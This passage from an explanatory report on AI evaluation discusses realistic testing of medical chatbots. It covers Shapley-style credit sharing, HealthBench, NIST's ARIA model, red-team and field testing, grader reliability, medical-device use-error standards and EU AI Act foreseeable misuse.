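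The company points out that training raises success from 40% to 55% with the default setup, and attributes 15 points of the failure rate to unskilled users. A critic replies that with the better setup, training adds only 5 points, from 70% to 75%. Both calculations are correct. Training and the better setup prevent some of the same failures, perhaps because much of what trained users learn is how to work around the bad defaults.

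The setup has the same ambiguity, since improving it is worth 30 points for ordinary users and 20 for trained ones. Doing both adds 35 points. Adding up what each remedy achieves alone gives 45, and adding up what each contributes when it comes second gives 25, so neither sum divides the gain correctly. One solution is to average over the two orders:

training: (15 + 5) / 2 = 10 points
setup: (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 points

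These do add up to 35. The averaging, known in economics as the Shapley value, is a reasonable convention for sharing credit or blame, but it doesn't follow from the data. The separate figures are more useful for practical decisions. A company that can afford only one remedy should fix the setup, which gains 30 points, compared with 15 for training. If it has already fixed the setup, it should consider whether another 5 points justify the cost of training. The 25% of attempts that fail even with both remedies could reflect the model's limits, faulty tasks or too little training.

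One change to a test can reverse the effect of another. In the Macquarie experiment, putting the cases in a patient's words raised accuracy when the models answered with a letter and lowered it when they answered in free text. A tester who tried only one answer format would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about wording.

Measuring an overlap takes many more people than measuring a simple difference. In the invented example, the overlap is 10 points, and with 200 people in each cell its standard error would be √(0.885/200) ≈ 6.7 points, where 0.885 is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells. A study would need about 700 people per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting the overlap at the usual 5% level, or 2,800 in all, compared with 1,298 in the Oxford trial.

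### Letting the system ask questions

The last of the five recommendations is the hardest to carry out, because the tester has to supply answers to questions that nobody can fully predict. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose using scripts written in advance instead of a model that plays the patient. Every system would then draw on the same facts, and none would benefit from a simulated patient who is unusually good at describing symptoms. The scripts would need a standard reply, such as "I don't know", for questions their writers didn't foresee. The group calls this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from its own work.

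OpenAI's HealthBench partly tests AI systems as they will be used. It has 5,000 multi-turn conversations, each with its own scoring criteria, and 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote the criteria, according to *Medmarks* (2026). A language model produced most of the conversations from situations that doctors had listed. The system under test writes the next reply, and its score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible, according to *TheraAgent* (2026). The criteria can reward the system for asking a good question, but nobody answers it, so the test can't show whether the final advice would have been right.

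Scores of this kind can also hide the most important failure. If a list of criteria gives 10 points for sending the patient to hospital and 30 for everything else, a reply that omits the hospital could still score 75%. A regulator should look at that criterion separately. HealthBench makes this possible with a subset of 3,671 examples that uses 34 standard criteria validated by several doctors, including some on emergency referrals.

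### Putting people in the test

Scripts can't show what users forget to mention or which advice they ignore. In *Beyond the leaderboard*, Brodsky interviews Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that researchers should evaluate the user and the AI together.

The ARIA programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to test AI systems as people will use them. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) has three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to check what a system can do. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally would.

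*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip. These were harmless substitutes for riskier tasks, and spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. Experts annotated 508 of the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. The table shows example scores that NIST (2025) published for the validity and reliability of three applications. The scale runs to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

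| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, avoiding spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each did a different task. Comparing one application's results across the three levels is more informative. Application C looked worst on fixed prompts and best with ordinary users, and Application B showed the opposite pattern. Testing with fixed prompts alone would have been misleading about both.

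The gap for Application C may come from the prompts. This task had only eight, and they jumped from a nut allergy to "the more raw, the better" to a patient with coeliac disease, a sequence few people planning a barbecue would enter. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, because the levels combined somewhat different ratings.

In all three examples, NIST's overall score equals the highest of the three levels. This suits a regulator who wants to know about the worst result, but a buyer would probably prefer to see all three. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how the scores combine and acknowledges that the method doesn't yet measure uncertainty well. For now, the paper considers the method better for describing systems than for comparing them.

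### Checking the questions and the graders

A test can copy real use closely and still have a wrong answer key. The doctor who checked the Macquarie group's 60 rewritten cases rejected eight for changing the facts or the urgency. The group also asked a doctor to review 15 replies that had been hard to grade. The doctor agreed with at least one of the two grading models about what each reply recommended, but the doctor's own view of the right advice fell within the answer key's range in only 6 of the 15 cases. A tester who checks only the graders may therefore miss a problem in the key, although this small, deliberately difficult sample doesn't show how often the key is wrong.

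Experts also disagree about quality. In GDPval, two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with humans 66% of the time. Even with a similar agreement rate, the automated grader could consistently favour one company's style, and more comparisons wouldn't remove that bias.

Evaluators should publish the model or product version, dates, prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts with each result, and explain what its margin of error covers. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. A model that gets the same 60 of 100 questions right on every run has a precise score on those 100, but its accuracy on other questions of the same kind is uncertain.

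Running each task several times shows how consistently an agent succeeds, which its average success rate does not. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to treat reliability as a goal of testing alongside accuracy. An agent with an 80% success rate might always succeed on 80% of its tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of success on every task. Over five runs, the first agent would complete 80% of the tasks every time, and the second only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. People could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they would have to check everything the second one did.

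### Use error and foreseeable misuse

Makers of medical devices have long faced the question of whom to blame when a device works but its user gets a bad result. Their international usability standard, IEC 62366, uses the term "use error" instead of "user error" because it doesn't assign blame. A use error is something a person does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The standard requires the manufacturer to describe who will use the device and where, identify use errors that could cause harm, design the device to make them less likely, and test it with representative users.

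The standard separates use errors from malfunctions and from "abnormal use", a deliberate violation of normal use that the manufacturer could not reasonably prevent through interface design. If a chatbot has all the facts and still gives wrong advice, the fault lies in the system. If a patient with a bad headache doesn't mention that it came on suddenly, that is a foreseeable use error. The Oxford participant who apparently held back facts deliberately might have shared them if the chatbot had asked directly, so even that case would be hard to dismiss as abnormal use.

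A test on these principles would begin with a list of user mistakes that could hurt someone, such as leaving out a symptom, misreading a conditional instruction or stopping before the end of a long reply. People like the intended users would then work through situations where those mistakes are likely. The testers would record each mistake as a finding rather than discard the result, ask the person what led to it, change the product and test again.

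Usability tests can be small because their main purpose is to find problems. A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing a mistake that one user in ten makes. But if none of the 15 makes the mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%, so a test this small can't show that a chatbot is safe for millions of people. A large product needs both small tests to find problems and large ones to measure how often they occur.

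Medical-device practice also ranks the remedies. A manufacturer should first make the design safer, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. By this ranking, having a chatbot ask about the onset of a headache is better than displaying a notice that tells users to provide complete information.

The EU AI Act uses a different term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It covers use outside the provider's intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour, even if the user means no harm. Asking a wellness chatbot whether to go to hospital tonight may be misuse in this sense, whereas asking a triage chatbot the same question but forgetting to mention a symptom is a use error within the intended purpose. A test of how people will actually use a system would include both cases.

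The Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to test against measures and thresholds set in advance. This would mean collecting unintended uses from conversations and complaints, writing test cases for each, and deciding beforehand how many failures are too many. Workado, for example, would have had to test its detector on marketing text, even if it had sold the product only for academic essays. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular trial with ordinary users, so a provider could still choose a weak test.

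These rules don't cover every chatbot. The Act's high-risk list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but coverage depends largely on the purpose a provider states. A product "not intended for diagnosis" may fall outside both the list and the rules for medical devices. The rules may therefore miss the products that people are most likely to use beyond their stated purpose. Regulators and buyers can still ask for the same tests where the law doesn't require them.

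### What realistic tests cost

Because real conversations contain private information, OpenAI removed identifying details before its study and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It also left out business customers, temporary chats and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The forecasts are therefore least certain for some of the uses where mistakes could have serious consequences.

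Outsiders can't obtain such records. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave more, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to find large problems, but not to rank similar models.

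Human grading takes a lot of time. For its main results, GDPval collected three outputs per task from each model and had three experts grade each one. Over 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model's outputs took about a year of full-time work.

Realistic tests are also slow. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) dates ARIA's public red teaming to September and October 2024, and NIST published its report in November 2025. By then, companies had released newer models, as they had before the Oxford trial was published. The results are therefore a poor guide to which product is safe today, but they remain useful for learning how people use chatbots, since habits probably change more slowly than models.

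The more closely a test follows one organisation's use, the less it helps anyone compare products across organisations. NIST now has separate projects for tailored tests and for comparisons. Its draft four-stage framework, TEVV-Athlon, helps organisations build tests around their own goals. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which NIST (2026) launched in July, scores all models in the same way on the same questions, which are kept hidden so that nobody can train on them.

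A company that releases a model every few months can't run an Oxford-sized trial each time. It could run an automated test on every release and a smaller study with real users once or twice a year, using the same tasks in both. The study would show whether the automated score still predicts what users achieve. In the Oxford trial, neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted this, and the researchers could discover that only because they also tested real users.
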